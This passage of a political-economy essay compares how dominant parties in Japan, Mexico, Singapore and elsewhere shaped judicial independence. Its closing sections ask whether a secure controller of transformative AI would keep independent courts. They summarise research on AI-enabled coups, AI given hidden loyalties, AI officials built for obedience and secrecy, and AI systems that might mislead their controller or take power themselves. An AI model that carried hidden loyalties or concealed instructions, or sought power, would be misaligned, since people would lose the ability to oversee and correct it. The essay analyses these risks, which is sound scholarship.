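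Researchers could also use these cases to test whether the Secretariat still penalises judges for their rulings. The method that Ramseyer and Rasmusen used for earlier disputes requires about ten years of postings after each decision. Most judges who preside over high court panels are near retirement, so the careers of their junior colleagues and of the district judges who ruled between 2021 and 2024 will be more informative. Their records will be long enough to compare in the early 2030s.

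## Courts under alternating parties and under other dominant parties

Other countries can provide evidence before the early 2030s. Japan's judges worked under a dominant party, but they also spent their careers in a hierarchy and trained in civil law, the continental European tradition based more on codes than on past judgments. Japanese records alone cannot show which of these made them cautious. Ramseyer compared postwar Japan with the United States and with Japan in the 1920s. Mexico and Singapore have also had dominant parties.

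### The United States

US federal judges are usually middle-aged when a president appoints them, and their careers have already shown their politics and their capacity for work. Rasmusen and Ramseyer stress that most of them then hear the same kinds of cases in the same town, for the same pay as their colleagues, until they leave. The American Chief Justice has no equivalent of Japan's Secretariat to decide their postings and pay. A party can therefore influence the federal courts when it fills a vacancy, but it has little control over the judge afterwards.

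Ramseyer (2009) points out that the appointing president's party helps predict American rulings only because the judges are independent. Judges who feared the current government would adjust their rulings to suit each new president, and the appointing president's party would soon no longer help predict those rulings.

Rasmusen and Ramseyer give the example of Harold Baer, a federal judge in New York who excluded 80 pounds of cocaine as evidence in 1996. They write that President Bill Clinton could do nothing but "fulminate". Baer reversed his ruling after a public outcry and a second hearing, which weakens the example. But he kept his court and his salary, and nobody could have sent him to a distant branch office if he had refused to reverse it.

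Congress can put some pressure on courts through their jurisdiction, the number of judges and the timing of pay rises, according to Ramseyer and Rasmusen. They mention the struggle between John Adams and Thomas Jefferson as a rare case of politicians manipulating judges' careers. In 1801 Adams's defeated Federalists created sixteen circuit judgeships and filled them with supporters. Jefferson's party took over that year in the first transfer of power between American parties, and it abolished the posts in 1802. Parties have reason to leave judges alone only if each expects the other to return to power, and Jefferson's party went on to win the next five presidential elections.

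Franklin Roosevelt was also politically dominant when he proposed adding justices to the Supreme Court, a few months after he had carried 46 of the 48 states. Ramseyer's argument predicts the attempt but explains the outcome less well, because senators from Roosevelt's own party helped to defeat the plan when they had little reason to expect to lose power soon. Alternation between parties can explain why later politicians kept life tenure for judges, but not where it came from, since the drafters of the US Constitution granted it in 1787, before national parties existed.

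### Japan in the 1920s

Japan's two main parties, the Seiyukai and the Kenseikai (later renamed the Minseito), took turns in government between 1924 and 1932, as Sogo (2025) describes in *Colonial and Overseas Development Policies of Imperial Japan under Internationalism*. If alternation alone were enough to make judges independent, they should have been freer in those years than under the LDP. Rasmusen and Ramseyer include the period in their repeated-game account because each party could expect to lose office but could not count on elections continuing.

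The election of May 1924 was the first in Japan to bring about a change of cabinet, according to *The establishment of party cabinets, 1898–1932*, and no other election did so before the war. The Emperor's advisers chose the later prime ministers, who then held elections once in office. Party government ended after about eight years, when junior naval officers and army cadets killed Prime Minister Tsuyoshi Inukai on 15 May 1932 (National Diet Library's *Notes on the Establishment of the KIYOURA Cabinet*).

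In the worked example, a government that sees only a chance *s* of elections surviving the year gives next year a weight of *d* × *s* instead of *d*. If *d* is 0.9 and politicians expect the system to last eight years on average, *s* is 7/8 and the weight is about 0.79. Two evenly matched parties with *c* = 1 and *b* = 3 need a weight above 0.5, so they would still leave the judges alone. With *b* = 1.5 they need a weight above 0.8, so the fear of collapse is just enough to make them attack the judges. On these invented numbers, insecurity about elections explains dependent courts only if judges could do little for a party in opposition. That may have been true in imperial Japan, where the danger to politicians came partly from armed officers.

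It is also unclear how dependent the courts were. Ramseyer and Rosenbluth (1995), in *The Courts*, find most scholars undecided. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson credited the Tsuda case with making judicial independence legitimate in Japan, yet also described intense pressure on judges to serve the state. In that case, the government wanted to execute Sanzo Tsuda, a policeman who had wounded the Russian crown prince in 1891, but the court held that the law allowed only life imprisonment. Chief Justice Iken Kojima led the resistance partly by lobbying the judges hearing the case, which somewhat undermined their independence even as he defended the court's.

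The Ministry of Justice administered the prewar courts, so a cabinet minister held the powers over judges' careers that the Secretariat later held. A party in office could influence judges more directly than the LDP could. This makes the 1920s a poor test of motive, because a difference between the two periods could come from the change in administration as easily as from the parties' expectations.

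### Mexico

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000, at first under other names. Presidents chose the Supreme Court's justices with little resistance from the Senate, and the justices chose the lower-court judges. Justices formally had life tenure, but many left early for other posts, so each president could soon appoint much of the court.

President Ernesto Zedillo proposed a judicial reform within days of taking office in December 1994. The reform retired all the sitting justices and cut the Court from 26 members to 11. New justices needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate and served staggered fifteen-year terms. A new council took over managing the careers of lower-court judges. One-third of either house of Congress could ask the Court to annul a new law, though annulment required eight of the eleven votes.

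*The “Case” for Independent Courts* (Davis 2024) opens with this reform as an example of a ruler who limits his own power, and cites the political scientist Jodi Finkel, who sees it as insurance against losing power. The timing fits her interpretation, since the PRI's share of the presidential vote had fallen from over 70 per cent in 1982 to about half in 1988 and 1994. The party lost its lower-house majority in 1997 and the presidency in 2000.

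Bargaining is another possible explanation. The PRI held 300 of the 500 lower-house seats, too few to amend the constitution alone, and the opposition National Action Party had its own reasons to want stronger courts. Zedillo also needed to restore confidence after a year that had included an armed uprising and the murder of his party's first presidential candidate. Insurance may have been one motive, but the new procedure for annulling laws did not cover election law, where a party afraid of losing had most to protect, until Congress added it in 1996.

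Mexico has since gone from alternating parties to a dominant one. No party held a lower-house majority between 1997 and 2018, and the Court ruled against presidents of several parties. A new party, Morena, won the presidency in 2018 and a larger victory in 2024. The Court had blocked its plan to put the National Guard under the army and its changes to election law. In September 2024 Congress amended the constitution to replace all federal judges with elected ones, and about 13 per cent of voters took part in the first judicial elections in June 2025. The government said voters would clean up a corrupt judiciary. Critics said bodies under Morena's control had screened most of the candidates. Ramseyer's argument would predict such a move from a newly dominant party, though Morena acted more openly and quickly than the LDP. A dominant party with the votes to amend the constitution has less need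 to put quiet pressure on judges through their careers.

### Singapore

The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed Singapore since 1959 and won 87 of 97 elected seats in May 2025. Singapore's courts follow the English common law. The prime minister advises on the choice of senior judges, most of whom are experienced lawyers when appointed and may normally serve until 65. They do not rotate through provincial posts as Japanese judges do.

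Businesses trust Singapore's courts, and since 2015 the country has also run an international commercial court that includes foreign judges. The theory of credible commitment predicts this, because a small trading state gains from promising investors a fair hearing whether or not its government expects to lose an election. Davis describes a similar division in China, where leaders have accepted some constraints in commerce but not in politics.

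Critics say the courts behave differently when the party has a stake. In 2008 the International Bar Association's human rights institute praised the courts' commercial work but was concerned about an actual or apparent lack of impartiality in cases involving PAP members or interests. The best-known examples are defamation suits, in which PAP leaders have repeatedly won large damages from opposition politicians. Some of those politicians went bankrupt, which barred them from sitting in parliament.

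The government rejects the charge, replying that the institute had offered no evidence of bias. It says ministers sue because an unanswered accusation of corruption would destroy trust in them. On this view, the plaintiffs win because the accusations are false. This defence is hard to dismiss in any single case, since Singapore's defamation law favours plaintiffs and an independent judge applying it might rule the same way. But it does not settle the matter, because the party wrote or kept that law.

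A judge's transfer in Singapore closely resembles the Japanese disputes. In January 1984 the senior district judge Michael Khoo acquitted the opposition leader J. B. Jeyaretnam on most of the charges over his party's accounts. Later that year Khoo moved to a post in the Attorney-General's Chambers. A commission of inquiry concluded in 1986 that the transfer was routine and that the government had not interfered. As with Japanese postings, a single transfer cannot show whether the reason was routine or political. Jeyaretnam was convicted after the prosecution appealed, and he lost his seat in Parliament and his licence to practise law. In 1988 the Privy Council in London, then Singapore's highest court of appeal, restored him as a lawyer and said he had suffered a grievous injustice. Parliament soon restricted appeals to London and abolished them in 1994.

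Singapore's judges defied the government in December 1988, when the Court of Appeal held that courts could examine the reasons for detaining people without trial under the Internal Security Act. In January 1989 parliament amended the constitution and the act to limit judges to checking procedure. The PAP had no need to punish the judges, because it could cancel the ruling within weeks. The LDP could not amend the constitution alone, so it would have found a ruling based on Article 9 much harder to undo. This may be one reason the treatment of individual judges mattered more in Japan.

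Rasmusen and Ramseyer write that a governing party's ideal judges have a reputation for independence but actually follow the party line. Singapore's critics describe its courts in roughly those terms. Singapore's record in commercial cases shows that a secure party can have reasons to accept independent judges, and its record in political cases is consistent with the claim that such a party will confine them to subjects where their rulings do it little harm.

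### Insecure governments that press harder

Mexico's reform came as the PRI weakened, but a weakening government may instead tighten its control over the courts. In *Judges and Politicians*, the political scientist Maria Popova argues that this is the normal pattern in regimes that hold competitive elections but are not settled democracies. She calls this the theory of strategic pressure.

- **Benefits:** Besides ruling on candidates and ballots, obedient judges can jail a rival's financial backers for tax evasion or refuse permits for his rallies. Such rulings help a weak government most where parties have few local branches and depend on one leader.
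- **Costs:** Pressing judges does not become more expensive when a government weakens. It needs no majority in parliament to withhold judges' benefits, ignore their rulings or have the tax police harass them.
- **Number of cases:** When an election is close, a business dispute or a municipal vote can suddenly matter. The government then leans on more judges, and each of them finds it harder to resist alone.

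A strong government can worry less about individual court cases. Popova's example is Vladimir Putin's government, which did not need to fight party registrations one by one in court after 2003 because it could change the registration rules by statute.

She tested the theory on Russia and Ukraine. In *The Role of Ukrainian and Russian Courts*, she counts at least 134 candidates who went to court over their right to stand in Ukraine's 2002 parliamentary election and 118 in Russia's in 2003. In each country, 18 per cent of the winners of single-member districts had been involved in such a case. Her wider evidence covers about 1,000 lower-court decisions from 1998 to 2004, including defamation suits against news media. Political competition was closer in Ukraine than in Russia, and Ukraine's courts were less independent (*Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral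 Democracies*).

A comparison of two countries cannot establish a general rule, and these two differed in more than political competition. Russia's judges also had better legal protection, which would predict the same result. Popova's *Politicians’ Capacity to Pressure the Courts* examines this explanation with qualitative evidence, which can make it less plausible but cannot hold the law constant.

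Her argument limits Ramseyer's without contradicting it. She expects the insurance logic to work in settled democracies. In newer regimes, politicians do not know whether the next election's winner will be allowed to take office, so they care mostly about the present. They may also have other protection, such as compromising material on their rivals. Japan after 1955 was a settled democracy by her definition, and she expects strong governments in such democracies to impose their wishes only occasionally, much as Ramseyer and Rasmusen describe the LDP doing.

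She also notes that most insurance theories concern high courts, and that only Ramseyer asks about lower-court judges. The distinction matters because high and lower courts can behave differently. The political scientist Gretchen Helmke found that Argentina's Supreme Court justices turned against governments that were about to fall, to protect themselves from the next one. A trial judge has less to gain from turning against a government early, and if he misjudges its weakness, he bears the punishment alone.

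### Autocrats at risk

Davis disputes Ramseyer's claim that a ruler without elections has no reason to make judges independent. Most autocrats lose power through coups or uprisings, and she argues that the fear of prison, exile or death afterwards makes independent courts more valuable to them. Such courts might soften their punishment, protect their property or preserve some of their influence.

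She tested this in two stages on autocracies from 1960 to 2010. Nobody can observe how threatened a ruler feels, so she first used 2,528 country-years of data to estimate the risk of a regime's collapse from three things a ruler can see: his age, civil unrest and economic crisis. Each point on a ten-point index of civil violence raised the estimated risk by about 11 per cent, and each year of the ruler's age raised it by about 1.6 per cent. Economic crisis had no statistically significant effect.

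In the second stage, she compared this risk with actual judicial independence, measured from 0 to 1, across 2,212 country-years. A one-unit rise in risk was associated with a 0.015 increase in independence, statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. She adjusted for the age of the court, national income, regime type and the ruler's years in office.

The effect is small, though its direction supports her argument. Single-party regimes scored 0.039 higher than the comparison group, a difference more than twice as large. Independence also rose slightly with each year the ruler had been in office. Neither result fits the idea that security leads rulers to control judges, because long-serving rulers and single-party regimes should feel safer than most.

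The measure of fear is also questionable. An ageing ruler may expect to die in office, and courts offer no insurance against that. The study defines an economic crisis as any change in GDP above 3 per cent, which, as worded, would include years of strong growth. Unlike the earlier study of 85 democracies, the second-stage model does not remove lasting differences between countries, so a country with both unrest and comparatively free judges could produce the association even if no ruler sought protection. Davis's result therefore gives some reason, though not a strong one, to doubt that elections are essential to the insurance motive.

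### What the comparisons can separate

| | Did parties alternate? | Elections | Judges' route to the bench | Legal tradition | Courts in political cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1955–93 | No | Free | Career | Civil law | Deferential |
| United States | Yes | Free | Experienced lawyers, for life | Common law | Often rule against the government |
| Japan, 1924–32 | Yes | Contested but insecure | Career | Civil law | Disputed |
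| Mexico before 1994 | No | Unfair | President chose justices, who chose lower judges | Civil law | Deferential |
| Singapore | No | Regular, fairness disputed | Senior judges mostly experienced lawyers | Common law | Critics allege deference |

Civil-law training is the easiest explanation for Japanese judges' deference to set aside. Ramseyer and Rasmusen observe that some modern European courts share the civil-law tradition but defer to governments less than Japan's courts do. They also reject Japan's autocratic past as an explanation, because it did not shape the rest of postwar government in the same way. If Singapore's critics are right that its courts defer to the government, deference requires neither civil law nor a career judiciary.

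The effect of free elections on courts is harder to separate from the effect of dominance. Mexico's PRI and Singapore's PAP both had advantages that the LDP lacked, so their courts might have deferred to any government that strong, whether or not it expected to win the next election. Comparing Japan with the United States does not separate the two effects, because the countries also differ in how they choose judges and in legal tradition.

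Italy is a closer comparison with Japan. The Christian Democrats sat in every government from the end of the war until 1994, elections were free, and career judges trained in civil law staffed the courts. Yet Italian judges became very independent. Since 1958 a council has managed their careers, and judges elect most of its members. Later laws made promotion depend mainly on seniority. In the early 1990s magistrates investigated so many leading politicians for corruption that the Christian Democrats collapsed.

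This counts against a simple link between dominance and dependent courts, but the Christian Democrats always needed coalition partners and faced the largest Communist party in the West. They may have thought defeat unlikely but still feared it enough to want insurance, as with a small *p* and a large *b* in the worked example. The LDP's leaders had less to fear because their main rivals, the Socialists, never won a third of the seats after 1958.

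## How far the argument fits a secure controller of transformative AI

All the governments compared so far, including the LDP's, needed people to run their ministries, armies and courts. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce that need sharply. Transformative AI means AI able to change economic and political life on the scale of the industrial revolution. A secure controller is a person or group that controls such AI and does not expect to lose that control. Between 1955 and 1993, the LDP's leaders also expected to stay in power, but with less certainty. If Ramseyer is right that expecting to stay in power removes the motive for independent courts, a secure controller should have even less reason than the LDP to accept them.

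The comparison between a secure controller and the LDP is an inference from Ramseyer's argument. None of the works on AI discussed here makes this comparison, and there is no secure controller whose courts could be studied. The works do address individual steps of the argument, mainly what changes when AI systems replace officials.

### How a group might gain secure control

An ordinary coup needs enough soldiers and officials to join in or stand aside. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state without them. They think this could happen in an established democracy, and they describe three ways:

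- Leaders of a government or an army replace their staff with AI systems that answer only to them.
- The people who build AI systems give them a hidden loyalty, which has no visible effect until an army or ministry has come to rely on them.
- A few executives or officials keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

A head of government might also gain control gradually and mostly within the law. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on the American presidency, argues that practical limits have restrained presidents more than the constitution has. One person cannot supervise nearly three million federal employees, who may delay an instruction, misread it or never hear of it. AI could remove this limit, for example by checking every memo and draft rule against a model trained on the president's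 speeches and orders. Rozenshtein adds that AI-driven threats could justify emergency powers that never lapse. But a president with perfect control of the bureaucracy would not be a secure controller while elections and term limits applied.

Others worry about a loss of control that nobody plans. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people's work. As AI takes over that work, institutions could drift away from what people want, even if each AI system does what its operators ask. Politicians may nominally stay in charge while relying on AI systems to draft and interpret laws. This process could therefore end with no secure controller to whom Ramseyer's argument would apply.

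*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. This second criticism matters more for whether a controller is secure. The means of correction include elections, courts, rival companies, foreign states and mutinies, and a company with the best AI systems for a year or two would not be secure in this sense.

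### Elections and the chance of losing

In Ramseyer's account, politicians keep courts independent when they expect elections to continue and think they might lose them. The LDP expected elections to continue but did not expect to lose. A controller who abolished elections would meet neither condition.

A controller might keep elections instead. Kulveit and colleagues think democratic procedures could formally survive while mattering less and less. Rozenshtein describes how a government could flood public debate with messages tailored to each voter, at almost no cost. A controller able to do that might hold regular elections and expect to win them all, which would make it more like the LDP than a dictator. Unlike such a controller, though, the LDP's leaders faced hostile newspapers, unions and universities that they could not drown out.

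Without elections, rulers mostly lose power through coups and uprisings, and AI could make both less likely. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders or let others overthrow the government. Automating these forces would weaken that restraint. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI also dramatically cuts the money and labour needed to watch a population, although governments spied on their citizens long before AI existed. Rozenshtein gives the example of Project Maven, an American military programme for analysing video, in which 20 people using AI now do work that once took 2,000.

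AI could also bring new dangers for a ruler. Someone might steal the systems, a foreign state might build better ones, or a developer might have secretly made them loyal to someone else. A controller could therefore be more likely to lose power than it believes, just as the LDP's leaders did not foresee losing power in 1993. But Ramseyer's argument depends on what rulers expect, so a controller who wrongly felt safe would still see little use for independent judges.

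### Whether a court could protect a fallen controller

Independent courts can be worthwhile for a ruling party that is unlikely to lose power if losing would be disastrous, as in the worked example. Losing would probably be far worse for a controller, who could be imprisoned or killed, than it was for the LDP, which kept its members, its money and most of its seats when it left office in 1993.

People do not always insure against unlikely disasters, though. Epperly and Zeng (2024), in a study of 85 democracies, note that few residents of the American Northwest coast buy earthquake insurance, although a full rupture of the offshore fault would be the worst disaster in the continent's recorded history. They conclude that people insure against large losses they can plausibly foresee. A controller who never seriously imagines defeat will therefore not seek protection against it.

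Suppose that a controller plans for thirty years and never returns once overthrown. If the chance of overthrow is 1 per cent each year, it can expect to spend about 14 per cent of the thirty years out of power. The table keeps the invented values from the worked example, with *c* = 1 for the yearly loss to the controller from having independent judges and *b* = 3 or 30 for the yearly value of their protection after a defeat. For the court to be worth having, the chance that a successor would honour it must be at least the figure shown.

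| Yearly chance of overthrow | Expected share of thirty years out of power | Chance of an obliging successor needed if *b* = 30 | Chance needed if *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | Court never worthwhile | Court never worthwhile |
| 1% | 14% | 20% | Court never worthwhile |
| 3% | 35% | 6% | 61% |

The last two columns show the harder problem for the insurance theory. The LDP's rivals would have faced further elections after taking office, so they might have had their own reasons to respect the courts. Someone who seizes the AI systems that made the last controller secure may become equally secure. On Ramseyer's reasoning, they would have no motive to honour a court either, and the fallen controller could never retaliate.

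Obedient courts could also endanger the ruler who made them obedient. Dependent judges may switch sides when a government weakens, as Argentina's Supreme Court justices did. An AI judge that followed the instructions of whoever controlled it would serve a successor as soon as the successor took control. A controller that took the possibility of defeat seriously might therefore want judges whom nobody, including itself, could redirect. It would have to accept their rulings while it remained in power, a constraint that the LDP declined to accept.

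### Replacing officials and judges

The LDP had to work through people who could defy it, such as Shigeo Fukushima, whose copies of the Hiraga letter reached the press, and the justices who protected strikers in the late 1960s.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, explain why AI officials would behave differently from human ones. Human subordinates may refuse to break the law, partly because a later government could prosecute them and partly because of their own moral and political commitments. Some also leak information, and conscientious officials and soldiers exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Unless the law requires otherwise, O'Keefe and colleagues expect governments to optimise AI systems for obedience and to build them to protect secrets. With such systems in the Sapporo District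 Court, the Hiraga letter might not have been needed, and if written, it would probably have stayed private.

Anticipatory compliance took years to establish among Japanese judges. Rozenshtein suggests that a model could predict a president's view on subjects the president has never considered, such as the labelling of organic food, with occasional checks to correct it. Such a model would anticipate the president's wishes like Ramseyer and Rasmusen's good butler, without the need for promotions or postings. The LDP's slow methods suited a party that expected to stay in office, but a leader who expected to lose the next election could have obedient AI officials immediately. Expected tenure would then have less effect on whether leaders could control officials and more on whether they wanted to.

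A controller might not need to replace judges, because court orders take effect only if officials carry them out, and it could instruct AI officials to ignore them. O'Keefe and colleagues add that AI systems may finish an unlawful action before anyone can ask a court to stop it. Japan's Secretariat seems to have penalised judges for granting injunctions, but a government that had already acted by the time a judge heard the case would have little reason to penalise the judge.

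Some disputes might never reach a court if AI prevented people from breaking the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that near-perfect enforcement by AI could make civil disobedience impossible and give unprecedented legal power to the people who control the systems. The Japanese cases on strikes and American bases reached judges because postal workers, teachers and demonstrators broke the rules and prosecutors charged them. If automated police had kept the demonstrators out of the Sunagawa base in 1957, the case in which the Tokyo District Court acquitted them would not have arisen.

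Governments are still early in this change. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, cites a US government inventory of 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch in April 2026, 1,818 of them in operation or on trial. The count does not show how many of those systems make decisions that officials used to make. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote the following month that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch. The argument also assumes that engineers can make AI systems reliably obedient, which nobody has shown for the systems a secure controller would need.

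### Who would still need a promise

Even a ruler who never expects to lose power may want independent courts because they make its promises credible, as Singapore's commercial courts suggest. How strong this motive would be after automation depends on which people the controller still needs.

Workers would probably lose most of their leverage. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that the state's need for educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers pushed governments towards mass schooling and wider political rights. They cite states that live on oil revenue as a warning, because these states tax their citizens less, answer to them less and buy the loyalty of important groups. If AI produced most of the income and the state then distributed it, citizens would depend on the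 state more than the state depended on them.

A controller needs investors most while it is still building its power. Data centres, chip factories and power stations are expensive, and independent courts could reassure the people who pay for them that nobody will confiscate their share. Once the systems earn enough to fund their own expansion, the controller has less need of new investors and more opportunity to cheat the old ones. Sensible investors would foresee this and demand a guarantee that the controller could not later withdraw. An ordinary court cannot provide one because it has no force of its own.

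Foreign allies might keep their bargaining power longer, especially if they had nuclear weapons, scarce minerals or advanced AI of their own. But they would have little reason to rely on judges in the controller's country. They would more likely ask for inspections or a tribunal abroad, neither of which would protect the controller's own citizens.

Davis reports an argument by the political scientist Jacqueline Sievert that an autocrat can also learn from lawsuits what people resent and which opposition groups have the resolve and money to fight. A controller with automated surveillance would need this information less. But people hide their opinions when they know the government is watching, while a lawsuit takes effort and so reveals how strongly someone feels. Courts could therefore still provide some useful information, as long as people believed it was safe to sue the government.

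AI might even make commitment easier. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could build government systems that automatically comply with court orders. If outsiders could verify that design and the controller could not change it, the controller's promise to obey courts would be stronger than any the LDP could make, because no official could quietly decline to enforce a judgment. Both conditions are hard to meet. Whoever can retrain a system can probably remove the rule, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask how anyone could be sure that a system has no hidden instructions to break the law in certain circumstances. Rozenshtein adds that developers still need to work out how to teach a model what following the law means.

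### Reasons to keep a court anyway

Members of a ruling group may want protection from one another. When General Augusto Pinochet's junta took power in Chile in 1973, the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police ruled together. The political scientist Robert Barros traces the limits in the junta's 1980 constitution partly to the other commanders' wish to restrain Pinochet. The constitution created a tribunal with power over the junta's own laws, and in 1985 the tribunal insisted on an independent electoral court for the coming vote on Pinochet's rule, which he lost in 1988.

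Protecting members from one another is probably the strongest reason for a secure controller to accept a court, because it does not require the group as a whole to fear defeat. It works only if each member holds some power that the others cannot take. Chile's commanders each had armed men. A group that divided access to its AI systems, so that no member could use them alone, might be in a similar position. If one member held all the access, the others could not enforce the court's rulings. Because the court would exist to protect the members, the public would benefit only by accident, as Chilean voters did.

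Death gives even a secure ruler a reason to think about successors. Davis mentions Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's president, who gave up his veto over the Constitutional Council in 2017, when he was 76. He resigned in 2019 but kept considerable influence. After violent unrest in January 2022, his successor replaced him as chair of the Security Council, parliament later cancelled his special privileges, and a court jailed one of his nephews for embezzlement. His reform was modest and came late in a long rule, and it did not bind the next president. A controller of transformative AI who wanted lasting protection for a family or a project would have to strengthen the courts much earlier. The controller might instead instruct its AI systems to carry out its wishes after its death, but that would help only if nobody else could change the instructions.

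A controller may also distrust its own AI systems. The first emperor of China's Ming dynasty abolished the post of chancellor in 1380 because he feared a powerful deputy. Later emperors could not handle all the paperwork, so senior officials attached a suggested reply to each document, a practice called *piaoni*. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares this with language models that draft for officials, since whoever writes the draft decides which options the ruler considers. It cites *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which a lawyer filed a ChatGPT-written brief that cited nonexistent precedents. The paper attributes the error more to the way of working than to the lawyer, because checking each citation took much more effort than accepting a fluent text.

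A LessWrong comment on *AI-enabled coups* raises the same difficulty for a person who uses AI to take over a state. That person has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to keep it under control, which could make it easier for the AI systems to take power themselves. Human judges who hear witnesses and read the original evidence could warn a controller that its systems had misled it.

However, auditors loyal to the controller could give the same warning without being free to rule against it. The controller needs people who are independent of its AI systems. If fear stopped them from reporting bad news, it would also have to give them some independence from itself. Judges who worked from AI drafts would not help much, because they would face the same temptation to accept the drafts.

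Finally, a controller might believe that people deserve a fair hearing. Ramseyer's argument is about incentives, so it doesn't rule this out, but such a belief doesn't reliably protect judges. In 1779 Frederick the Great of Prussia jailed several judges because he believed they had cheated a poor miller of his rights, and his successor cleared them. Frederick cared about justice but trusted his own judgment over theirs. A controller with equally strong convictions and better information might be quicker to overrule a court it thought mistaken.

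### What Japan kept

Japan's courts were dependent only in a narrow range of cases and handled the rest honestly. A secure controller could well let its courts do the same, since a lawsuit over a debt or a car accident does it no harm and predictable rulings are useful to everyone. *Superintelligence and Law* suggests that AI agents could write more consistent laws than people do, which might strengthen the rule of law. But it also warns that AI systems could produce rules that are neither general nor public, which it regards as arbitrary power. Citizens could learn little from honest rulings in ordinary lawsuits about how a controller's courts would treat its opponents.

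The largest difference between the LDP and a secure controller of transformative AI is that the LDP faced free elections. Whatever Japanese judges tolerated, voters could still remove the party, as they did in 2009. Postwar Japan therefore cannot show what dependent courts would allow under a ruler whom no election could remove. Mexico under the PRI and the autocracies in Davis's data are closer to that situation, though their rulers still depended on human soldiers and officials.
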